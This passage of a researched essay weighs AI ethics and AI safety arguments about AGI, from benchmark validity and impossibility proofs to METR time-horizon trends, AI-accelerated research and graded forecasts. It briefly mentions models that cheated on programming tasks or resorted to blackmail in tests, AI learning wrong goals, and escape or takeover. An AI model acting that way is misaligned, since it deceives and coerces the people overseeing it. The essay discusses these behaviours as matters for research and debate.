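The shared name also lets one product benefit from another's reputation. In her lecture, Bender acknowledged that biologists have found protein-folding models useful, but complained that this makes it harder to criticise the chatbots sold under the same label. She wants anyone who calls their work "AI" to explain why it isn't "slop". Her article also cites Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, who argue that the pursuit of AGI has roots in eugenics, though their argument is more about motives than about what machines will be able to do.

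Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that the term "AGI" is unclear. The sixteen authors include Margaret Mitchell, who worked with Gebru on model cards. They describe six "traps" that the pursuit of AGI makes worse, including an illusion of consensus, in which people don't notice that they are using the same word for different goals. OpenAI publicly defines AGI in terms of outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. An agreement with Microsoft reportedly tied it instead to systems that can generate at least $100 billion in profits, and a company could reach either target without reaching the other.

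Another trap is "generality debt". Blili-Hamelin and colleagues found at least eight senses of generality in machine learning, such as handling many kinds of task, coping with unfamiliar data and surprising the people who test the system. Most papers don't specify which sense they use. This lets researchers promise a general system and put off deciding what it is for. Testers also can't easily check a product that is supposed to do everything. The remaining traps are bad science, pretending that technical goals involve no values, letting goals win through luck or money, and excluding affected people and other disciplines. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want the field to pursue many specific goals and involve more people in choosing them.

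Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would drop the term "AGI" even if researchers defined it better, because "intelligence" and "general" sound so promising that careful definitions won't prevent hype. They concede that one 2023 proposal, which sorts systems into levels rather like the standards for self-driving cars, avoids some of the problems, and that they can't rule out other proposals doing better.

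That is a decent reason to stop using the term "AGI", but it has little bearing on what engineers will build. A forecaster can instead ask when machines will outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, as the adversarial collaboration did. That question is also imprecise, but forecasts about it can still be proved wrong. In discussing the traps, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues show how fashion can distort research by pointing to the decades when the field neglected deep learning for reasons that later proved misguided. Current language models are built with deep learning, so the same example also shows the risk of dismissing a research programme too early.

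Bender's description of separate systems fits chess programs and protein models well. It fits language models less well, since a single model can translate a letter, write a program and explain a tax form. Bender replies that a system trained on enormous amounts of text will produce plausible imitations of language in many fields. But people can check whether the translation is accurate and whether the program runs. The disagreement is then about how good the work is and how to measure it.

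### What do the tests measure?

In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) questioned the construct validity of tests meant to measure general abilities. They argued that a benchmark is a limited collection of items that somebody chose, so a high score doesn't justify a claim about "visual understanding" or "language understanding" as a whole. They compared these tests to a museum in a 1974 children's book that is supposed to contain everything in the whole wide world. The Muppet Grover visits rooms including a "Carrot Room" and a "Tall Hall", and finds the outdoors behind a door marked "Everything Else".

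"AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark" examines two of the most influential benchmarks. ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, took most of its categories from an English dictionary database made for another purpose. About 45% of its pictures came from the United States, and only around 1% each from China and India. The creators of GLUE, a test of language understanding, asked colleagues for ideas, received 30 proposals, and narrowed them down partly for practical reasons such as licensing. They did not start from a theory of what understanding language involves. Even so, Microsoft announced in 2021 that beating the human score on a successor to GLUE was an important milestone "toward general AI".

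Raji and colleagues argued that expanding general benchmarks would not help. They recommended benchmarks for specific tasks, along with other methods such as audits, error analysis and tests designed to make a system fail.

A later review, *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), suggests that the problem is widespread. In it, 29 experts examined 445 language-model benchmarks from major conferences. About 78% of the articles defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered any evidence that the test measured the right thing, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. One example the review gives of how a test can mislead is a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the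 arithmetic easy, so a good score doesn't show how well a model handles harder arithmetic.

In the review, two experts who examined the same article agreed only moderately, and the articles date from 2024 or earlier. A test can also work well even if its makers never published evidence that it does. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) therefore goes rather far in concluding that the lack of such evidence makes many benchmarks "largely useless".

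Flawed benchmarks can understate a model's abilities as well as overstate them. About a fifth of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed require answers in a strict format, so a correct answer can be marked wrong. Benchmarks may also miss the most worrying abilities. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions, none of which dealt with evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. These flaws weaken public benchmarks as evidence either that AI is becoming dangerous or that it isn't.

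Some evidence of AI progress doesn't depend on benchmarks. If a model writes a new proof, mathematicians can check it without a theory of intelligence. Construct validity becomes a problem again when someone concludes from the proof that the model could do a mathematician's job. Raji and colleagues were mostly objecting to inferences of that kind. They deliberately set AGI aside to examine more modest claims about vision and language, so their paper gives a reason to distrust certain evidence of progress but doesn't predict where progress will stop.

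### Products that didn't work

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that many AI products on the market do not work, and it opens with cases like these. An automated system in Michigan wrongly flagged more than 20,000 people for unemployment fraud. One of them, Brian Russell, filed for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. A tenant-screening tool attached a false arrest record to Davone Jackson, who then spent nearly a year in a small motel room with his nine-year-old daughter. A facial recognition trial by New York's transport authority reportedly had an error rate of 100%, but the programme went ahead.

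"The Fallacy of AI Functionality" examines 283 incidents from 2012 to 2021 in which a failure of the technology itself caused harm, drawn from a database of more than 800 incidents compiled with help from journalists. It sorts the failures by cause. Some products attempted the impossible, such as software meant to detect "criminality" from a face, which no engineering can fix because the face doesn't contain that information. Others had design faults, lacked safety features, or developed problems only after release, when real people used them. In the last group, the vendors had exaggerated or faked what the product could do.

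Raji and colleagues complain that critics of AI often believe the sales pitch too. They use the historian Lee Vinsel's word "criti-hype" for criticism that exaggerates a technology's power in order to warn about it. For example, people who ask whether a hiring tool is fair may forget to ask whether it can identify good employees. Raji and colleagues call fears of losing control of a highly intelligent system "extremely premature", because people with these fears assume that the industry can already get AI to carry out whatever goal it is given.

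Someone who has spent years on such cases has good reason to discount company announcements. Suppose Marta, the auditor from the earlier example, has examined twenty products and found that five did what the vendor promised. When another company announces a breakthrough, she might reasonably start by giving the claim a 25% chance of being true. Then an independent laboratory runs a test that working systems pass 90% of the time and broken ones 10% of the time. If the system passes, her estimate should rise to 75%. If it also passes a second test that is equally accurate and independent of the first, her estimate should rise to about 96%.

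So her scepticism is sensible at first, but it should not take much good evidence to change her mind. How quickly she should change it depends on whether the tests are independent. If both laboratories use questions that leaked into the training data, the second pass adds almost no evidence.

Marta's twenty products may also be the wrong comparison. Raji and colleagues selected cases because something had gone wrong, so their collection shows how products fail but not how often. They note that many "intelligent" systems in public agencies are simple models that follow hand-written rules. The poor record of these systems is good evidence about vendors and careless buyers, but weaker evidence about what the largest neural networks will be able to do in five years.

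Another problem with their remark about losing control is that AI safety researchers don't assume developers can make AI follow any goal they choose. Much of safety researchers' work is about systems that learn the wrong goal. A product can fail because it is too weak for the job, like the facial recognition system in New York, or because it is good at something its developers didn't want. Examples of the first kind of failure do little to rule out the second.

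### Can mathematics rule it out?

In 2024 the cognitive scientists Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues published what they called a formal proof that creating human-like or human-level cognition is intractable. A problem is intractable if the work needed to solve it grows so fast with its size that no realistic computer could finish. In their argument, an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, tries to learn human behaviour from data under ideal conditions. Each data point pairs a situation with what a person did in it.

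Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, sets out the problem before criticising the proof. Ingenia has a way of drawing samples and a limit on program length. With more than a negligible chance of success, she must find a program A within that limit for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n).

Here s is a situation, B_s is the set of behaviours suitable in it, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and n is the size of the input. The fraction is the chance of picking a suitable behaviour at random. The term ε(n) is a small margin, which may shrink as n grows but no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed number d, so A only has to do slightly better than guessing. If Ingenia can't achieve even that, copying a whole human mind looks hopeless.

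The proof uses reduction, a standard technique for showing that a solution to one problem could be used to solve another that is already known to be hard. The hard problem here, Perfect-vs-Chance, gives strings of bits, each labeled 0 or 1, with a guarantee that either some short, efficient program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to decide which is true. If Ingenia had her method, it seems she could do this easily by running it on the samples and checking whether it returned a program that beat a coin toss. Since Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, van Rooij and colleagues concluded that no such method exists.

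Guerzhoy objects that the proof uses the word "data" more broadly than the story does. The data in the story record what people do, but the data in the proof can come from any source that a computer can sample efficiently, including sources designed to be unlearnable, such as the output of a cryptographic scrambling function. Human behaviour is much more orderly. Chess players follow the rules, for instance, and natural images have a structure that a learner can exploit. The proof shows that no method can learn from every possible source, which computer scientists already knew, but it doesn't show that human behaviour is one of the unlearnable sources.

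He tests the proof by replacing human behaviour with the labels of the photographs in ImageNet. The same mathematics then "proves" that no computer can learn to classify the photographs, but neural networks did so in 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

Repairing the proof would require a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour and a demonstration that its structure doesn't make it learnable. The repair would also have to account for inductive bias, a learner's built-in preference for certain kinds of pattern, which can make a particular problem much easier than the general one. Guerzhoy also considers repairing the proof by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm in their heads, including unlearnable ones. But human working memory is small, and people who do long calculations usually write down the steps, which a model could then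 learn from.

His objection seems decisive against the theorem as a proof about AGI. He doesn't claim to have shown the opposite, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved that AGI is inevitable.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue on different mathematical grounds that human beings are complex systems whose behaviour no model can capture, whether or not it runs on a computer. They add that intelligent action takes place in "non-ergodic" surroundings, where even a very long record of the past doesn't reveal the odds of what comes next. They reject appeals to theorems showing that large neural networks can approximate a huge range of functions, and to the principle that a universal computer could simulate any physical process. They also reject rising benchmark scores as evidence against their view, citing leaked test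 questions, flawed tests and developers who optimise for the score.

Even if those replies fail, Landgrebe and Smith would still have to show that machines can't reach the imperfect standard that people do. People have no exact model of their unpredictable surroundings, yet they manage well enough to run hospitals and fly aircraft. A machine that competes with them doesn't need an exact model either, and it doesn't need to reproduce a human being. Häggström's point about evolution also counts against Landgrebe and Smith, since evolution is a blind process and it produced people who meet that standard.

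### Slow progress outside the laboratory

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI methods are improving quickly, but doubt that the effects on society will be sudden. Researchers first have to invent a method, companies have to turn it into products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations have to change how they work. Each stage has its own pace, and the later ones tend to be slow.

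The main historical example these researchers use is the electric motor. Factory owners who only swapped a steam engine for a large electric motor gained little. The big gains came after they redesigned their buildings and reorganised the work around many small motors, which took decades. A hospital that buys a diagnostic model faces a similar job. Somebody has to decide who checks the output, who is liable for mistakes and what junior doctors should now learn. Rules and caution slow adoption further where errors can kill, and test scores are a poor guide to any of these obstacles.

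The argument so far is about the effects of AI, and someone could accept all of it and still expect extremely capable systems next year. Narayanan and Kapoor extend it to capabilities because they think such systems would have to learn from the real world. If a system has to work in hospitals to become a good doctor, hospitals that adopt it slowly will also slow its learning.

The best reply to the argument that slow adoption will limit AI's effects is that some organizations can adopt it quickly. A company that builds a model can use it the same day, without needing approval from, say, a hospital board. If the most important early use of AI is research on AI itself, as in the *AI 2027* scenario, capabilities could grow quickly inside a few companies before most offices had adopted the technology. A system that escaped control could also do harm before AI was widely adopted.

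Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that research inside a company can't replace years of contact with patients, customers and courts. That may be true of medicine and law, where the results of a decision can take years to appear. It is less convincing for programming and mathematics, where a model's answer can be checked within minutes. The strength of their argument therefore depends largely on how far the skills models learn in programming and mathematics carry over to fields like medicine and law.

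## Why do AI safety researchers expect far more capable systems?

Many AI safety researchers expect skills in programming and mathematics to carry over to other work, or think that AI good enough at AI research would soon master other skills too. They point out that human-level machines are physically possible, that AI has improved quickly on most measures, and that AI has begun to help build its successors. Some are unsure about all of this but think that even a modest chance of far more capable systems is a reason to prepare.

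### Brains are physical systems

The human brain is a physical object, and no known law of nature limits its abilities to living tissue. A machine could therefore in principle do whatever a brain does. In the 1955 proposal that gave AI its name, McCarthy and his co-authors made the stronger conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it. Bender objects that calling this a conjecture spared them from having to support it, and regards the computability of learning and intelligence as an "unfounded assumption".

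She is right that nobody has proved it. But the argument from possibility doesn't depend on simulating the brain, just as building an aircraft doesn't depend on simulating a bird.

People who expect AI to far exceed human ability add that the brain is unlikely to be the upper limit on intelligence. It runs on about 20 watts and has to fit inside a skull, whereas an engineer can fill a building with chips and make thousands of copies of a trained system. This makes superhuman ability plausible, although more thinking won't help much with a problem that depends on a ten-year medical trial.

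Nobody can use the argument to predict when such machines will arrive. For thousands of years before the Wright brothers flew in 1903, people could see from birds that heavier-than-air flight was possible. Physicists worked out in the 1930s that fusion powers the Sun, but engineers are still trying to build a commercial fusion plant.

### More computing, higher scores

For dates, forecasters turn to trends. One of the oldest concerns a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI found that loss fell along smooth curves, now known as scaling laws, as they increased computing power, data and model size. For computing power the curve was roughly

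loss ∝ C^(−0.05),

where C is the amount of computing used in training. Ten times as much computing multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, so it cuts the loss by about 11%. Developers could train small models, extend the curve and estimate the loss of a much larger model before paying for it.

Scaling also gets expensive because, under the formula, each further 11% cut in the loss takes ten times as much computing as the one before. And no one can tell from the loss what a model will be able to do. An 11% cut might bring smoother prose or a new ability to find bugs.

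The research group Epoch AI tracks abilities more directly with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. A single benchmark stops being useful once the best models get nearly everything right. Epoch AI avoids this problem by estimating the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together, much as chess ratings compare two players who have never met through their games against others. Its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, five points above the previous best. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the top score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

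It is hard to say how much better a model is if it scores five points higher. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that a degree Celsius is the same amount of extra heat anywhere on the scale, while no measure of AI has an equivalent unit of "better". This is as much a problem for people who say AI is improving exponentially as for people who say it has stopped improving.

High scores also don't guarantee good work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's office. None of them, not even the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard it sets for its employees. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the three measures that show faster progress mostly cover programming and mathematics, and Epoch AI warns that abilities that are harder to check may not have sped up in the same way.

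### Longer and longer tasks

The best-known trend is in the length of the tasks that AI can complete. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people typically take to complete tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It reflects the difficulty of the tasks rather than how long the model works, since a model that succeeds is usually several times faster than a person.

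METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b),

where p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, H is the 50% horizon, and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose H is two hours and b is 1. The model then has a 50% chance on a two-hour task, a 20% chance on an eight-hour task and an 80% chance on a half-hour task, so its 80% horizon is 30 minutes. A manager who needs dependable work should care more about the 80% horizon.

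The curve averages very uneven results. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The original paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. It gave OpenAI's o3 a horizon of about 110 minutes. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. After METR revised its set of tasks, a forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, estimated recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling roughly every three and a half months.

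Small differences in the doubling time lead to large differences in the horizon. A horizon that starts at one hour and doubles every d months reaches 2^(t/d) hours after t months. If it doubles every seven months, it reaches 16 hours, or two working days, after 28 months. If it doubles every four months, it reaches 128 hours, or more than three working weeks, in the same time. After another 28 months, the slower trend gives 256 hours and the faster one 16,384, or about eight years of full-time work.

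Measurements get much worse long before that point. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the tests contained few tasks hard enough for it. METR has warned since May 2026 that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks, and it later added longer, more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the new results that November, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

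The pace of growth is more certain than the time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger specialists, which ErnestScribbler had no data to test.

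A tenfold increase in the length of tasks AI can complete is also harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes are hardly harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. This makes some of the earlier growth less impressive than it looked, but it doesn't explain how models went from two-hour tasks to twelve-hour ones.

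A more practical reason to expect a slowdown is that companies can't keep scaling up reinforcement learning so quickly. *METR Time Horizons* attributes much of the recent speed of progress to this method, which used to take up a small share of companies' computing power. A company that uses 1% of its computing power on it can increase that tenfold without much trouble, but a company that already uses half cannot. The post therefore predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, though it still gave a median of three years until AGI.

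### Shorter tasks in real offices

METR's tasks are unusually tidy. Each is self-contained and has clear instructions, and a computer can score the result. METR says a two-hour task is best thought of as two hours of work for a newcomer, such as a freelancer, rather than for someone who knows the project. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean a model can replace a programmer for a day.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolated horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. Extrapolation gave the best models an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. That was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its internal research work, which would be about 12 minutes. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

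Naam discusses several objections. The extrapolation used the Epoch index, which may be a poor guide to time horizons. Anthropic may be far ahead of its competitors, and some of the tasks that staff gave to AI may have been impossible. These could explain part of the difference, but their effects would have to be very large to explain a factor of 133.

The trends are strong evidence that AI will continue to improve quickly at work a computer can check, but much weaker evidence about work that depends on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

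### AI that helps build AI

The steepest forecasts assume that AI will make its developers more productive, whereas extending a trend usually means assuming that the people behind it will be about as productive as before. Faster developers would build better AI sooner, which would make them faster still. Researchers call a runaway version of this an intelligence explosion.

Better AI can do more of the research that improves AI, but the easy discoveries are made first, and the remaining ones may need huge experiments. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on which effect is stronger. Suppose capability, on some agreed scale, takes 12 months to double, and each later doubling takes 70% as long as the previous one. Any number of doublings would then fit within 12 / (1 − 0.7) = 40 months. In practice, chips, electricity or something else would impose a limit, but progress before that point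 would be extraordinarily fast. If each doubling instead takes 10% longer than the last, ten of them take about 16 years.

Evidence about the size of the effect is recent. For *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR gave participants eight hours to make a model-training program run faster, randomly assigning each person either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The study was a pilot with a single task on which progress was easy to measure.

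*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes a broader study, in which a small team from METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing roughly 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 when the team included models from other companies. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published two weeks later, also describes coding agents speeding up research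 but performing unevenly.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its forecasts in response to METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was already speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Taking 80% of the doubling on a multiplicative scale gives a similar figure, since 2^0.8 is about 1.74. Making overall progress 1.7 times as fast is a bigger effect than making staff 1.7 times as productive. If researchers spend half their time waiting for experiments that AI can't shorten, making them 1.7 times as fast at everything else raises overall progress by only about 26%.

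All the forecasters in the group now think that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They roughly mean AI good enough at research that a company would rather rely entirely on it than on a team of the best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

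Their simple extrapolations point to dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. They also took their more detailed model and kept only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7 figure, which gave a median of February 2027. But less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of that model gave such a speed-up by November a chance of under 4%. They take this surprise as a reason to doubt the model, but it is also a reason to doubt the measurement. Several of their methods rely on METR's estimate or on figures from Anthropic, so the agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it seems.

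Others have also moved towards very short timelines. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

Ege Erdil, an AI economist who co-founded the start-up Mechanize, expects slower progress. In a debate on 27 November 2026 that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. That is more than a decade later than the AI Futures Project expects superhuman researchers, but still early enough to affect most current university students for most of their careers.

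### Preparing without being sure

Someone who doubts all these forecasts may still want to prepare. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) answers the objection that superintelligence is too far away to worry about by pointing out that making it safe could take even longer than building it. Superintelligence could also arrive earlier than expected.

The usual way to make this precise is to multiply the size of a loss by its probability. Suppose a government believes that an AI catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening and would cost $50 trillion. The expected loss is $1 trillion, so a $10 billion programme that removes a tenth of the risk saves $100 billion on average and is easily worth its price. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration gave a median probability of 0.12% for an existential catastrophe. At that probability, the same programme would save only $6 billion on average,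 less than it costs.

Critics object that this reasoning can justify anything if the imagined loss is big enough. Suppose extinction would prevent 10^16 future lives. A one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction then equals an expected loss of 10,000 lives, so anyone who describes a terrible enough catastrophe can demand money to prevent it. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger persuades a man to hand over his wallet by promising him an enormous reward.

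The objection works against tiny probabilities that nobody can support with evidence, but less well against the median estimate of 20% among the concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration. People routinely insure their houses against fires that are much less likely than that. The calculation should also include the downsides of caution. Slowing down AI could delay a cure for someone who is already ill, and strict controls could give a few companies or governments more power.

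So the probability of disaster matters, and there are different ways to estimate it. Yampolskiy quotes the writer Michael Shermer, who objects that doomsday scenarios depend on a long series of conditions, any of which could fail. A scenario that needs five steps, each with a 50% chance, has a probability of only about 3%. Yampolskiy answers that there are many routes to disaster, including people building dangerous AI on purpose. Ten independent routes at 3% each would give a total of about 26%. But the routes are not independent, because most of them require very capable AI and would all fail if it never arrived.

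### Can the safety case be proved wrong?

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), Matthew Barnett, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, the founders of Mechanize, accuse the best-known advocates of AI safety of protecting their theory from evidence. They criticise *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. The book predicts that AI trained by anything like current methods will end up with alien preferences and, once it is powerful enough, kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them.

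Barnett and his co-authors complain that Yudkowsky and Soares's book relies on parables and an analogy with evolution instead of experiments. Its online appendix lists real misbehaviour, such as models that cheated on programming tasks or resorted to blackmail in tests, but the critics see these as very human failings. Yudkowsky and Soares discount a chatbot's good behaviour because its training would make it seem friendly whatever its real goals were. The critics compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings in homemade cookies plans to poison the office. They conclude that the theory explains events only after they happen, and that its methods are closer to theology than to science.

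Bad behaviour can reasonably count as much stronger evidence than good behaviour. A bank learns little from the honesty of a cashier who knows the cameras are on, but it learns a lot from one theft. A commenter on the essay also argued that some dangers may not appear until systems are very capable, so their absence today proves little. Even so, Yudkowsky and Soares need to say what would reduce their confidence. One candidate would be a reliable way to inspect a model's goals directly, if they agreed in advance on what a reassuring result would look like.

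The charge is also mainly about what powerful AI would want, so it doesn't apply well to forecasts of how capable AI will become, many of which come with dates. For example, Anthropic had predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a safety researcher defined the prediction more precisely so that events could refute it, and put its chance of coming true at about 6%. That estimate came before METR's work at Anthropic, but it shows that safety researchers will criticise an early date in public. The AI Futures Project also publishes regular revisions to its forecasts, and its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) opens by reminding readers that the group had promised to move its dates both earlier and later.

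In October 2025, Will Douglas Heaven, an editor at MIT Technology Review, made a broader accusation by comparing belief in AGI to a conspiracy theory. He argued that the idea is flexible enough to survive failed predictions, and that it offers believers a hidden truth and a promise of salvation or doom. The comparison fits some of the rhetoric, and vague definitions of AGI do make it easy to postpone its predicted arrival without admitting a mistake. But conspiracy theorists usually explain missing evidence by saying that someone has hidden it, whereas METR publishes its methods and much of its data, and critics such as Fithian have used them to find faults.

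The way believers talk also can't settle whether they are right. The AI Futures Project's forecast of superhuman AI researchers in 2027 is specific enough to test. It will have been wrong if there has been no deliberate slowdown and companies are still competing to hire human researchers in January 2028.

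## Whose predictions came true, and who changed their mind?

The deadlines for many older AI forecasts have passed. Sceptics were generally wrong when they named a specific thing that language models could not do, while people who expected rapid change were generally wrong about when it would happen. But few of these forecasters clearly belong to AI ethics or AI safety. AI ethics researchers seldom publish predictions with dates, and many of the boldest forecasts of rapid change came from company executives.

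### Keeping score

In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor graded twelve forecasts about that year. One was correct, one was partly correct, and ten were false or probably false. Nine of those ten overestimated AI. In the tenth, her own, Taylor underestimated AI's progress. She had made up a small puzzle about repeated words in 2023 and guessed that AI would still fail at something similar in 2025. She also warns that the sample is skewed, because people who make striking predictions about the near future tend to expect AI to be impressive.

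AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) covers eleven well-known forecasts, five of which had a verdict by September 2026. Only one of the five had come true, a forecast that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of language models, prefers to bet on predictions about AI. In 2022 Elon Musk said he would be surprised if AGI had not arrived by 2029. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) offered him a bet in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*. Musk did not accept. Marcus later made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had just left OpenAI. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they listed ten tasks and agreed that if AI could do eight of them, it would be strong evidence of general AI.

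| Prediction | Who and when | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The institute's own AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010 | Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, 2001 | Wrong |
| Deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, so hospitals should stop training them | Hinton, 2016 | Wrong |
| A pure language model could not work out "three plus five" or give useful advice on fending off a bear | Bender and Koller, 2020 | Wrong on arithmetic the same year; today's chatbots can do both |
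| AI would win gold at the mathematical olympiad by 2025: 2.3% (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | It happened in July 2025 |
| No AGI by 2029 | Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022 | Open |
| AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025 | Musk, April 2024 | Wrong |
| AI would do fewer than eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027 | Marcus, betting against Brundage, December 2024 | Open |
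| No single system would do more than four of those tasks by the end of 2025 | Marcus, 2025 | Right |
| AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months | Amodei, March 2025 | Wrong |
| AI would probably not write a top-quality number theory paper on its own by 2030 | Daniel Litt, March 2025 | Litt conceded in August 2026 |
| AI could cause an incident with billions in damage or hundreds of deaths in 2025 | Brundage, 2025 | Probably wrong |
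| AI would score 85% on a leading programming benchmark by mid-2025 | *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Wrong; the best score that summer was about 75% |
| AI would be able to do everything a computer science degree teaches by late 2026 | *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Disputed |
| AI could remove half of entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years | Amodei, May 2025 | Open; no such rise by late 2026 |
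| AI improvement would stall | An essay in the magazine n+1, late 2025 | Wrong so far |

Bender and Koller's prediction about arithmetic failed almost immediately. In May 2020, a few weeks before they presented their paper, OpenAI described GPT-3, a pure language model of the kind they had in mind. After seeing a few examples, its largest version could add two-digit numbers almost without error. It got only about 9% of five-digit sums right, but it could easily handle "three plus five". This result does not settle their claim about meaning, and Bender has said that "stochastic parrot" is not a hypothesis.

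Marcus has done better, partly because he asks for reliable performance on long and varied tasks. His bet with Brundage covers ten tasks. Four are things an ordinary adult might do, such as following the plot of a new film, two require expert skill, and four are at the limit of what anyone can do. The loser donates to a charity the winner chooses, giving $2,000 if Marcus loses and $20,000 if Brundage does. On money alone, Brundage should accept only if he is at least 91% sure of winning (20,000 / 22,000 is about 0.91).

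The bet sets a very high threshold for AI. Three of the tasks are writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays and making Nobel-calibre discoveries, all with little or no human help. If an AI did only the other seven, Marcus would still win. On the public prediction site Metaculus, 54 forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance in *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. The site also showed a 96% chance that, before 2030, AI would manage more than two of the achievements Marcus had proposed. A person could therefore expect Marcus to win and AI to do several things he had used to define AGI.

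### Why the dates were wrong

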